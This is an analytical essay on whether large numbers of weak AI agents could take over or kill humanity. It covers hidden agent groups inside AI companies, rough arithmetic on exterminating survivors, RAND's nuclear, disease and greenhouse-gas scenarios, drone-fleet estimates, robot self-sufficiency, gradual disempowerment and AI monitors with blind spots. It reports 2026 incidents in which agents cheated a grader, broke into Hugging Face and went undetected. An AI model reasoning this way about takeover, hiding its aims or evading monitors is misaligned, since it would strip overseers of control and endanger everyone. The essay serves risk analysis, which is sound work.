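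Variety among machines is a stronger defence against a fixed program than against agents that can work out a new attack for each machine, as the adaptive worm did. But variety also makes it harder for copies to cooperate. Copies scattered across millions of different devices would need a way to communicate that people couldn't shut down. The agents at OpenAI lost their first board when the company rebuilt a single service. The copies would also have to agree on what to do with the network once they had it.

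Cotra worries more about agents that stay inside an AI company. She thinks the best models will probably be able to keep a hidden group running there within about six months of the August report, and that such a group could recruit later, more capable models. She judged the July incident to be more than halfway from the cheating people had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is a personal impression, and a hidden group would need to be much more secretive than the July agents, which made little effort to hide from people because they were trying to fool a grader.

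## What it takes to kill everyone, and to keep running afterwards

A group of agents that nobody caught would still need some way to kill people. Killing off a species doesn't in itself take intelligence, since a fungus can do it. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of amphibians. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* (Zipkin and DiRenzo, 2022) reports that it has played a part in the decline of at least 500 amphibian species and the extinction of 90.

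Animals that people carry to new places have also driven many species extinct. Invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%, according to *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that predators are much more likely than competitors to drive a native species extinct.

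Most of the victims were far easier to wipe out than humans would be. The chytrid fungus does most harm to species that live in few places or within a narrow band of altitude, and even among amphibians some species and individuals survive it. The species most vulnerable to invaders live on islands, where they have little experience of predators and nowhere to flee. On Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, black rats came ashore from ships in 1899 and brought a parasite. The two native rat species collapsed within five years, and by 1908 people believed both were extinct.

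That is the only mammal extinction with good evidence that disease was the main cause, according to MacPhee and Greenwood's *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (2013). They think a single outbreak could end a species only under the most extreme conditions. A very lethal disease tends to leave a few scattered or immune survivors and then run out of hosts.

Humans number 8.2 billion and live on every continent. Unlike frogs facing a deadly fungus, they can notice that others are dying, close borders, isolate themselves and look for a treatment. But an AI might search for the people it missed, which a fungus cannot do with frogs. Intelligence therefore matters most after the first wave of deaths, when the attacker has to find people who are hiding.

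### The last survivors

An attack that kills 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people leaves 82 million, roughly the population of Germany. A second attack that kills 99% of the survivors leaves 820,000, a third leaves 8,200, and a fourth leaves about 80. After a fifth, it is still more likely than not that someone is alive.

More generally, if each of N people independently survives with probability s, the chance that nobody survives is about

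e^(−Ns)

For a 99% chance of extinction, Ns has to be about 0.01, which means each person's chance of survival is about one in 800 billion. The attacker might not need to go that far, because a tiny group of survivors could die out on its own. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If that is the minimum, an attacker would still have to kill all but about one person in two million.

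These sums assume that every round is equally deadly, but later rounds may kill a smaller share of people because the survivors tend to be those who were hardest to reach. Suppose one person in a thousand, or 8.2 million people, lives somewhere so remote or well protected that each round kills only half of them, while everyone else still faces a 99% chance of death.

| Rounds | Survivors if everyone is equally exposed | Survivors if 8.2 million are hard to reach |
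|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 million | 86 million |
| 2 | 820,000 | 2.9 million |
| 3 | 8,200 | 1 million |
| 4 | 82 | 510,000 |

After one round, the two cases look almost the same. After four, the second has about 6,000 times as many survivors as the first, and it takes 23 rounds in the second case to get down to one survivor. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how repeating an attack mostly kills the people who were already vulnerable to it. GPT-5's repeated attempts at METR's tasks followed the same pattern, with more tries helping only on the tasks it sometimes solved.

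An attacker could kill more people by using more than one method, because people who escape one weapon may be exposed to another. A submarine crew might survive a nuclear war but would eventually have to come up for food. Survivors would also have lost hospitals, farms and trade, so an ordinary drought or epidemic could kill a group that would once have coped. But each new method has its own essential steps, and one of those steps might be beyond weak agents.

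### RAND's three scenarios

For RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one that would disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report at length.

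They examined three threats that people often call existential: nuclear war, disease and a deliberately overheated climate.

Of the threats RAND examined, it found nuclear weapons the least likely to cause extinction. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads, or one for every 680,000 people. Even if an AI launched all of them at the places with the most to burn, they would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few to contaminate all the world's farmland. RAND considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give it a part in launch decisions, it might deceive leaders with false messages or sensor data, or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke list six ways AI in or around nuclear forces could raise the risk. Any of these could kill billions of people, but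 RAND found no plausible way for one to cause extinction.

RAND could not rule out extinction by disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and many communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. RAND therefore concluded that an AI would have to take further action against isolated groups after the pandemic had killed most people. The AI would also need human helpers or capable robots to act in the physical world.

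The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND calculates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable. RAND calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear what AI would contribute. To release 300 million tonnes within ten years, someone would have to make 30 million tonnes a year without anyone questioning its purpose.

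The study is limited as evidence about weak AI for two reasons. "Conclusively" is a strict standard, so failing to find a scenario that meets it is weak evidence about scenarios that nearly do. RAND also examined what an AI would have to do, but did not estimate how intelligent it would have to be.

### What numbers could supply

Vermeer writes that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

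- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it.

An AI needs no skill to acquire a destructive objective, because a person can give it one. A larger population of AIs is more likely to include some with such an objective, though a few among a million may not get far if the rest don't share it.

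Having many agents helps only partly with physical systems. They can search for security holes in the software that runs a chemical plant, and may find one if the plant is connected to a network. But they need robots or people to carry a drum across the yard. They could hire them if they had money, so a large R could replace skill here.

Agents can try to persuade thousands of people and need only a few to agree, but everyone they approach is also a possible witness. Suppose one person in a thousand agrees to help and one in a thousand reports the request to somebody who stops the campaign. The agents then have a 50% chance of finding one helper in time. If they need ten helpers, the chance is about one in a thousand, because they have to find each one before anyone reports them, with a 50% chance each time. More agents wouldn't improve these odds, as with any attempt that can raise the alarm.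 Better judgement about whom to approach, or a more convincing cover story, would improve them a great deal, and both depend on individual capability.

More copies of a program don't help it survive without people either, unless some of those copies control machines that can do the maintenance.

The fourth requirement, surviving without human maintainers, may be too strict for the climate scenario. The report lists three minimum capabilities for that scenario: organising large-scale chemical production, concealing it, and having extinction as a goal. It presumably omits survival without maintainers because the gases would keep heating the planet after every computer had stopped. An AI that had already released enough gas could therefore cause extinction even if it stopped running first.

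In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND skipped the most likely route, in which an AI takes control first and kills everyone later by whatever means it likes. Killing 99.99% of people would not cause extinction, but forcing a surrender can take far fewer deaths. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, it killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, roughly 0.01%, and the country surrendered. Once in control, an AI could take centuries to kill everyone.

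This is a fair criticism of RAND's scope, and it means the weapons would have to do less, but it doesn't make the AI's task as much easier as the figures imply. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could occupy it, and most expected to live if they gave in. People who knew their conquerors meant to kill them all would have much less reason to surrender. The AI would have to hide its intention throughout, or hold power so securely that it didn't need to. Weak agents would probably find either difficult unless people had given them the power voluntarily.

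The Observatory also objects that RAND's researchers tried to predict the plans of something far cleverer than themselves, which might find a fourth method. This objection has little force for weak AIs, which would have to rely on methods that people already know. RAND's three scenarios are therefore a better guide to what weak AIs could do than to what a superintelligence could do.

### One drone for each person

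Armed drones appear to solve the problem of finding survivors, because they can search for them. In about 2018, Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, estimated in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* how many drones it would take to kill everyone. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and assumed each small drone would destroy itself in killing one person. The cheapest drones with a camera then cost about $30, so 10 billion of them would cost $300 billion. He took $100 billion as the most a superpower would spend on such a weapon, which allows $10 per drone, and thought mass production could bring the price down to about $1.

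Paying for the drones may be the easiest part. At 100 grams each, a billion drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes, and only large cargo ships could carry them. A small drone can fly for about ten minutes on its battery, covering one or two kilometres, so larger machines would have to bring it close to its target. Small fuel-burning engines might extend the range to about 1,000 kilometres, but the remotest islands would still be out of reach. The drones would also have to recognise people without help, and keep working through bad weather for days or even years.

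Turchin has less confidence in defences, because nets, lasers, guns and jamming all have weaknesses, and good protection is so expensive that only a few thousand people could have it for long. He allows hundreds of drones for each person in a bunker, warship or other defended site. Even with millions of people in such places, this adds only about a billion drones to the total. Submarines are the best refuge, because their crews can stay underwater for six months or more.

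His total assumes that no drone aimed at an ordinary person ever fails. If each attack succeeded half the time, the number needed would depend on whether the attacker knew who was still alive. With perfect information, it could send another drone only where the last had failed, and would need about two per person, or 16 billion for the present population. With no information, it would have to send 33 drones after each person to bring the expected number of survivors below one, or about 270 billion in total. At $10 each, the first fleet would cost $164 billion and the second $2.7 trillion. Tracking survivors across the whole planet is harder than flying a drone into someone, and avoiding that task by adding drones is expensive.

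Such a fleet would also be enormous compared with consumer drone sales at the time. Turchin cites a forecast that companies would sell 67 million consumer drones in 2021. At that rate, making one for every person alive today would take more than 120 years.

Turchin puts the chance that drone swarms alone cause extinction at about 1%, which is his judgement rather than a calculation. Extinction by drones alone would require cheap production, huge stockpiles, defences that lag behind, a delay in the arrival of much more capable AI, and an order to attack everyone. He thinks drones are much more likely to add to the damage of a world war in which armies also use nuclear and biological weapons. Each weapon would reach some people the others missed.

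### Weapons and factories that already exist

Turchin argues that if some country had already built a robot army large enough to reach everybody, the program that turned it on humanity would need only to find a person, kill them and repeat. He writes this program in a few lines of code. It can be that short because the army's designers would already have solved the hard problems of recognising people, reaching them and getting past their defences. The weak model in the adaptive worm similarly relied on software that skilled people had written.

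A standing army of this kind is a very large R, and it lowers the capability threshold c\* to whatever gaining command requires, which could still be a lot. Turchin expects nuclear forces to resist giving an AI control because they are cautious and afraid of being hacked. If a government had already put an AI in command, that AI would need no skill for this step.

An AI's intelligence would also affect which weapons it used. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at each level of AI intelligence. Turchin suggests that even a mildly superhuman AI might not have time to invent new weapons and would use those armies already had. An AI of ordinary ability would have even less choice. If RAND is right about nuclear warheads, existing weapons are not enough to cause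 extinction, and nobody has a drone for every person. Current stockpiles therefore lower the skill needed to cause a catastrophe much more than the skill needed to cause extinction.

Automated factories could close that gap. Agents that could not design an electric motor might still be able to order a million from a plant that runs itself, and Turchin expects that factories able to build robots could also help to build more factories. But machines multiply much more slowly than software. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, whereas AI algorithms do so every year or less. Each new robot also has to be finished before it can help to build others. People therefore have far longer to notice that something is wrong in a factory than in a data centre.

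### Who would keep the power on?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that the AI would then probably stop running too. Power stations need staff, and so do the factories that make their spare parts. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each stage depends on a few companies in different countries. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and even rival companies have found it hard to copy.

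An AI might be able to work all this out, but it couldn't be confident of that without trying. AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would be risking everything on skills it had never tested. It could test them first, but an AI learning to run its own electricity grid and chip factory is much easier to spot than one lying about its intentions. It could also keep the experts it needed alive and force or persuade them to work, but there are a great many of them, spread across the world.

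One reader objected that the post never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious ways to reduce these difficulties. The reader wrote that the AI would certainly need people for some time, and that the interesting question is how long.

An AI whose only goal was to finish the killing might not need to keep running for very long. With present chips, a thousand copies would need about 500 kilowatts, which a solar farm with batteries might supply for a few years without anyone maintaining it. But hunting the last survivors could take longer than the chips last. If each round takes a year in the example with 8.2 million hard-to-reach people, about 128,000 would still be alive after six years, when most of the chips would be wearing out. A store of unused chips would keep the AI running longer, if it had machines that could install them.

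An AI would need much more to keep running after humans were gone. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the AIs would have to repair what they had. Then they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations to run them. Later they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and deal with pollution from their own industry.

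Cotra stresses that AI self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might know how to run a power station but be unable to do it if people had kept the physical work for themselves. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, disagreed with Cotra in a 2026 debate. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. His favourite example is a small wheeled robot that delivered lunches at an American university six years earlier. It worked well, and he wrote that such robots might soon be everywhere, but they still aren't, and he can't say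 exactly why.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects their bodies are adequate but their AI is not, in which case better AI would make existing robots useful. Lee thinks their hands are far worse than human ones, and that the robots use too much energy and break down too often. He adds that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could recover the rest by trial and error.

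Much of the difference in dates comes from the number of robots required. Cotra talks of millions, while Lee talks of 100 million or even a billion. If manufacturers built 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and doubled output every year, the total built would pass a million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Durability matters just as much, because the size of a fleet is yearly output multiplied by how long each robot works. Ten million robots a year would maintain a fleet of 100 million if each lasted ten years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week.

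Cotra and Lee agree that before AI is fully self-sufficient, there is a stage in which it makes the decisions and people do the physical work, perhaps wearing head cameras and getting instructions through earpieces. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee doesn't dispute it. She wonders whether the number might drop to thousands well before it reaches zero. Lee doubts that, because mines, forests and telephone poles are spread across the world, and each needs somebody nearby for the 1% of the work that a machine can't do. The number matters for a takeover because a few thousand people is few enough for an AI to coerce, or to recruit from those willing to help.

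Turchin describes one version of the whole plan in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He assumes a world without superintelligence and without nanotechnology, the microscopic self-copying machines that appear in many accounts of extinction. An AI takes control of one country, probably behind a human figurehead, and builds an economy of robots there that can maintain themselves and make more robots. It then attacks the rest of the world with several kinds of weapon at once. The AI needs the robot economy before it attacks because, if it still relied on human power workers, anyone could defeat it by cutting the electricity.

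Turchin's plan shows that extinction doesn't strictly require superintelligence, but weak agents would struggle to carry it out. The robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of today's world economy. Turchin suggests that building it may take about a year, and admits that hiding it could be difficult. If Cotra's forecast is right, self-sufficiency is still several years away even with the world's companies working towards it openly, so a year seems far too short to achieve it secretly in one country.

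Turchin also notes that an AI could kill everyone, itself included, without robots, though it would need them to rule the planet afterwards.

### An AI too foolish to be deterred

The AI Impacts argument is about what an AI would choose to do, so it applies only to an AI that sees that it depends on people and cares whether it survives. A stupider AI might do neither, which would make it more dangerous in that respect than a clever one.

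An AI that could manage the rest of the plan would probably know that power stations need staff, since any modern chatbot can explain this. But capable agents sometimes overlook a fact their whole plan depends on. For instance, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool a check that did not exist.

Indifference is more plausible, since an agent whose task ends this afternoon has no reason to care whether it has power next year. AI Impacts accepts that its argument fails for an AI without long-term goals, but adds that such an AI would also have less reason to seize the world's resources, and so less reason to kill everyone. This is a good answer for an AI that acts on its own account, but not for one that a person has told to kill everyone, because the motive then comes from the person. AI Impacts itself points out that some human killers mean to die along with their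 victims.

An AI too foolish to foresee losing its power supply won't be deterred by that prospect, but it will still need power to keep searching for survivors. The search will end when its servers stop.

An AI that disregards its own need for power could therefore cause extinction only by methods that continue without it. Of the three methods RAND examined, long-lived greenhouse gases fit best, but they require years of secret production on an industrial scale. It is hard to imagine an AI that could run and hide a chemical industry for a decade without noticing that it needs electricity, but easier to imagine one that knew and didn't care. Disease also spreads without computers. RAND thought that reaching isolated communities would take further action, for which the AI would still need power, but it left the question open. If a disease could kill everyone unaided, an AI's need for people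 would not protect them from one that didn't care about its own survival.

The more agents there are, the more likely it is that some of them don't care whether they survive. Suppose that a thousand separate groups of agents each have a 1% chance of not caring. At least one group almost certainly won't care. If any single group could cause extinction alone, self-preservation would have to restrain all thousand, and it almost certainly wouldn't. If the task needed most of the groups, the ten or so reckless ones could not do it without the others, who would have a strong reason to stop them.

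## If people hand the resources over

Agents don't need to steal computers or capture weapons if companies, armies and governments give them control. This route may require less of each AI than any other. An agent that gains resources legally doesn't have to hide, break into anything or coordinate with other agents, and nobody has to want the final outcome. Each agent only has to do one job at a lower cost than the person who does it now.

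An AI could replace a worker even if it does the job less well. Suppose a clerk costs an insurer $20 per claim and gets 1% of claims wrong, while an AI agent costs 50 cents and gets 5% wrong. If each mistake costs the insurer $100, the total is $21 per claim for the clerk and $5.50 for the agent, so the insurer saves money even though the agent makes five times as many mistakes. The clerk is cheaper only if a mistake costs more than about $490, and the insurer may not count that cost if customers bear it. Employers could therefore give weak agents a lot of routine work early, but they would be reluctant to give them jobs in which mistakes cost the employer a lot.

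### From replacement to lost control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they can't run without them. Employers need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did all this work, economies and governments would no longer need people, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

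The process begins with ordinary competition, as companies that insist on human staff lose business to rivals that don't. A human expert takes years to train, whereas anyone with an AI agent's weights can copy it almost at once. Employers also pay taxes on human workers that they don't pay on software. The expectation of automation speeds up the process, because people stop investing in skills that may soon be worthless. Workers may also see the danger late. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything.

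Companies then come to depend on their agents as supervision lapses. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines a company that gives an agent detailed instructions for each advertisement. After a successful year, the staff simply tell it to produce the next campaign, and may give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. By then many of the people who used to do the work have probably left, so switching the agent off would halt the business. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AIs could become embedded across society in this way and gain influence that people can't reverse.

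Taking back control is harder when a government doesn't depend on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can more easily ignore taxpayers because they depend less on them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the same, and it could order automated police to break up a protest without the risk that human officers would refuse. Taxing the machines to pay everyone an income would feed people, but it would leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes or labor.

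In the last stage, the economy stops producing what people need. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to labour. Without wages or some other income, people would have little influence on what companies made, and machine-run businesses would increasingly produce for one another. Kulveit and colleagues call the result relative disempowerment if people live comfortably but have little say. It becomes absolute disempowerment if they can no longer meet basic needs, for example because machines outbid them for land and energy.

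All this assumes that machines beat people at nearly every kind of work. No single agent has to be that versatile, since thousands of narrow specialists could divide the jobs. But as long as one essential job needs people, those who do it can strike, and whoever runs the economy has a reason to keep them alive. So some of the agents must be capable enough to do the hardest essential job, which may well be a physical one, such as repairing power lines in a forest.

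### Control without a plan

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a related loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing anything people can measure, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that work. But many things people want are hard to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging complaints, and machine learning will find both methods by trial and error. Christiano expects companies and governments run this way to drift towards producing impressive figures, while people lose the ability to correct these institutions.

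Large numbers of weak agents are well suited to persuading people to hand over resources when success is measurable, because they can make many attempts and see which ones work. A million mediocre agents could find the message that wins an election by testing thousands of versions, without understanding the voters. But they would be little better than one agent at working out which candidate would serve those voters best.

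Christiano calls this outcome going out "with a whimper". People lose power but don't go extinct. They may get richer for a while, and human values survive as one weak influence among many. In a more violent version, some systems seek influence for themselves. They behave well while that earns them more influence, then stop behaving well during a war or cyberattack, when so many automated systems fail at once that people can't recover. This version requires much more capable AIs, because they have to understand their situation and outthink whoever checks them.

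Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, emphasizes competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that continue no matter which agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

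Critch tells three versions of a story about a "production web" of automated companies. In the first, software replaces managers before engineers, and the companies abandon banks for digital currencies. In the second, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies. Each version ends with companies that trade among themselves and use up things people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Fixing or removing one company changes little, because a competitor takes its place.

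A market also lets groups of weak agents carry out a large task without anyone planning all of it. In the million-step puzzle that small models solved by voting, each agent made one move, but people had written the strategy. Companies that trade with one another can run a whole economy although none of them understands all of it. However, a market only coordinates what somebody will pay for, and nobody in Critch's story pays to find the last survivors. His companies are also not made up of weak agents, since their software can replace chief executives and their robots can build almost anything.

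### From disempowerment to death

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicide" for events that kill all or almost all humans, so the term is broader than extinction. It sorts these events by who, if anyone, intends the killing. In unintentional omnicide, nobody does, and people die as a side effect of industrial progress.

The example begins in 2026 with language models that handle business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people come to see them as friends. Within a few years some countries give robots legal rights, and politicians come close to promising that they will approve whatever their AI advisers recommend. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons. They pledge their earnings to charity, apart from small dividends to their creators and supporters. Soon they do almost all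 paid work and are also the main customers. At this point people have lost most of their economic and political power, but they are still alive.

People start to die when land becomes worth more for running machines than for farming. Owners cover fields with solar panels and other equipment, and the food supply shrinks. In some regions, pollution poisons people but doesn't affect machines. People protest, but the robots outnumber them and kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years of the world giving up farming, most of the remaining people starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy.

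The machines in this story are physically and intellectually superior to people, so beyond its early stages the story is of little use for judging weak AI. It also depends on an enormous economy. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland. Solar farms produce a rough average of 10 watts per square metre, so covering all of that land would yield 160 terawatts, more than 40 times the electricity the world uses now. Famine would begin long before solar farms covered all the cropland, but even a fraction of that expansion would take decades at ordinary rates of growth. An economy that doubled every year could complete the whole expansion in less than six years.

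Some people would also survive a famine by fishing or by farming land that machines don't need. A change to the whole planet would be harder to escape. In RAND's greenhouse-gas scenario, the AI had to hide its production of the gases for years. If people had lost control of industry, machines that had some use for these gases could release them openly, which would remove one of the most demanding parts of the plan. But people would have to be unable to stop the factories for years after they knew what was happening.

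Disempowerment need not end in death. At $3 a day per person, feeding everyone would cost about $9 trillion a year, which is less than a tenth of present world output and under 1% of an economy ten times larger. Humans would go extinct only if the share of output spent on feeding them fell to almost nothing everywhere. A single country or charity that kept feeding a few thousand people could keep the species alive.

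The best reply is that disempowered people would depend on this generosity forever. If it had a 0.1% chance of ending permanently each year, the chance of it ending within a thousand years would be about 63%. Critch is far more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 he gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction, with the last deaths most likely in the 2040s. This is his personal judgement about AI with general abilities at or above the human level.

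### Which agents would spread

A population of agents can change without any agent or person planning it. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection applies to AI if agents differ from one another, new agents resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. People create these conditions when they customise agents, copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

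Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" agents, by which he means those that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must obey the law, so it will often make more money. Agents that are hard to switch off will also tend to last longer.

Small advantages add up. If one kind of agent spreads faster than the rest by a fraction s in each generation, its numbers relative to theirs grow over n generations by a factor of

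(1 + s)^n

A trait that starts in one agent in a million and spreads 5% faster reaches half the population after about 283 generations. That takes about 24 years if companies replace their agents monthly and about nine months if they replace them daily. If customers notice the trait and avoid it, its share shrinks each generation until it dies out.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection directly. They gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions. In one market, every answer earned the same amount, right or wrong, and agents paid for each token they wrote. Over 25 rounds, their output fell by about half and their accuracy fell from 37%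 to 10%. Nobody had told the agents how the market worked, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

The experiment supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can happen without a plan, but it is weaker evidence that selection produces selfishness. The agents became cheaper and worse at arithmetic, but the results don't suggest that they began to seek power. In another market, which fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%. It also rose to 67% when the researchers replaced agents at random, so selection may explain only part of that improvement. Buyers may get good agents if they check for what they care about, but if they look only at the price, they may fill the economy with agents weaker than the ones they started with.

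Selection could even protect people. The writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat humans kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model of when this might be true. Copies of one AI model tend to fail together, and for now people do much of the work of restoring them. If people mostly restore the AIs that have helped them, helping people makes an AI more likely to be restored after a failure. Selection can then favour helping, even though it uses resources the AI could have used to copy itself.

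AIs' dependence on human help protects people only if people can accurately identify the helpful AIs and the AIs cannot restore themselves too easily. This protection can weaken as the AI population grows, because human help is spread more thinly. It can also weaken because checking which AIs are helpful takes effort while everyone shares the benefits, so people are tempted to leave it to others. Even if some helpful behaviour survives, it may be too little to keep humans alive.

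In the model, AIs that can't restore themselves never drive the human population to zero, because their numbers shrink as people become fewer. The result rests on simplified assumptions, and it doesn't cover damage that continues after the machines stop, such as a warming climate. Still, it fits the argument that weak AIs that need people for maintenance would struggle to outlive them.

### Could people stop it?

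Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out how people tend to resist new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, creative workers have gone on strike to demand rules on AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them to organise. Laws also differ between Europe, China and the United States, so the handover is unlikely to happen at the same speed everywhere.

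Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and he expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it. In one version of Critch's story, governments can't shut the automated companies down without a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. Christiano thinks some countries might slow down but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. The pressure to keep up is weaker if the technology fails often, because a country loses little by declining to use unreliable agents.

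Property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, so owners could lose theirs even if they kept pace with the machines by paying AIs to manage their investments. Unlike workers, people who live entirely on investments have no wages to fall back on. Formal authority can also outlast actual power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in what they are. Critics reply that monarchs resisted losing power, and that the English beheaded Charles I and the French beheaded Louis XVI. If people resisted losing control in the same way, the AIs or their human allies would have to win a fight, which takes far more capability than doing clerical work cheaply.

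Tom Davidson raises two further objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Handing decisions to a trustworthy AI could be an improvement, because human leaders can be selfish and incompetent. People may also be able to deal with the problems of a gradual process as they appear, which is much harder in a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that by the time the problems are obvious, people may have lost the means to deal with them.

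The evidence from 2026 suggests the handover has begun but is far from complete. In September, according to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. Claude plays a leading role in part of Anthropic's research, which suggests agents direct some work as well as carrying it out. But AI companies are unusually keen to use their own products, so their use of AI is a poor guide to its use on farms or in government ministries. Even the best models fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Lo and Zhao judge that people still have considerable influence over which AI systems are funded, used and copied.

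But people already depend on AI to supervise AI. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed a model to read the transcripts, and Anthropic needs automated monitors because its agents make far more decisions than human staff could review.

Weak agents might slow their own adoption by making visible mistakes. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, which shows that a serious failure can make even a company in a race pause. But staff had failed to act on several earlier warnings. Mistakes also slow adoption only if someone notices them and suffers for them. The agents in the token market got most of their sums wrong and stayed in business. Christiano adds that if people fix small failures efficiently, they may never see a medium-sized failure that frightens them into acting before a very large one.

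A very large failure is a more plausible danger from weak agents than a machine economy that no longer needs people. Suppose copies of one mediocre model ran the ordering, transport and payment systems for most of the world's food, and all made the same mistake in the same week. Millions might starve if nobody remembered how to do the work by hand. But the machines would soon run short of fuel, parts and repair crews too, so the survivors would not have to compete with them for farmland.

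## Opposition, and whether weak AIs would get the chance first

The capability threshold for success, c\*, rises with the opposition, D, as it did in the archive example when the guards arrived sooner. In the self-copying experiments, D was close to zero because nobody was defending the machines.

### Find, isolate, switch off, go without

People can't act against agents they haven't noticed. In the summer of 2026, models being tested attacked several real organisations without their developers' permission. Each attack went undetected for at least several days, and some for weeks or months, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

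OpenAI changed its alarm system after the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. The 30-minute rule may matter more than the monitor, since staff had seen warning signs for weeks and let the tests continue.

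Monitors also have blind spots. Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of them every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 only in some runs. Running more copies could help with those 12 but probably not with the 20 it always missed, so correlated errors hurt defenders as well as attackers.

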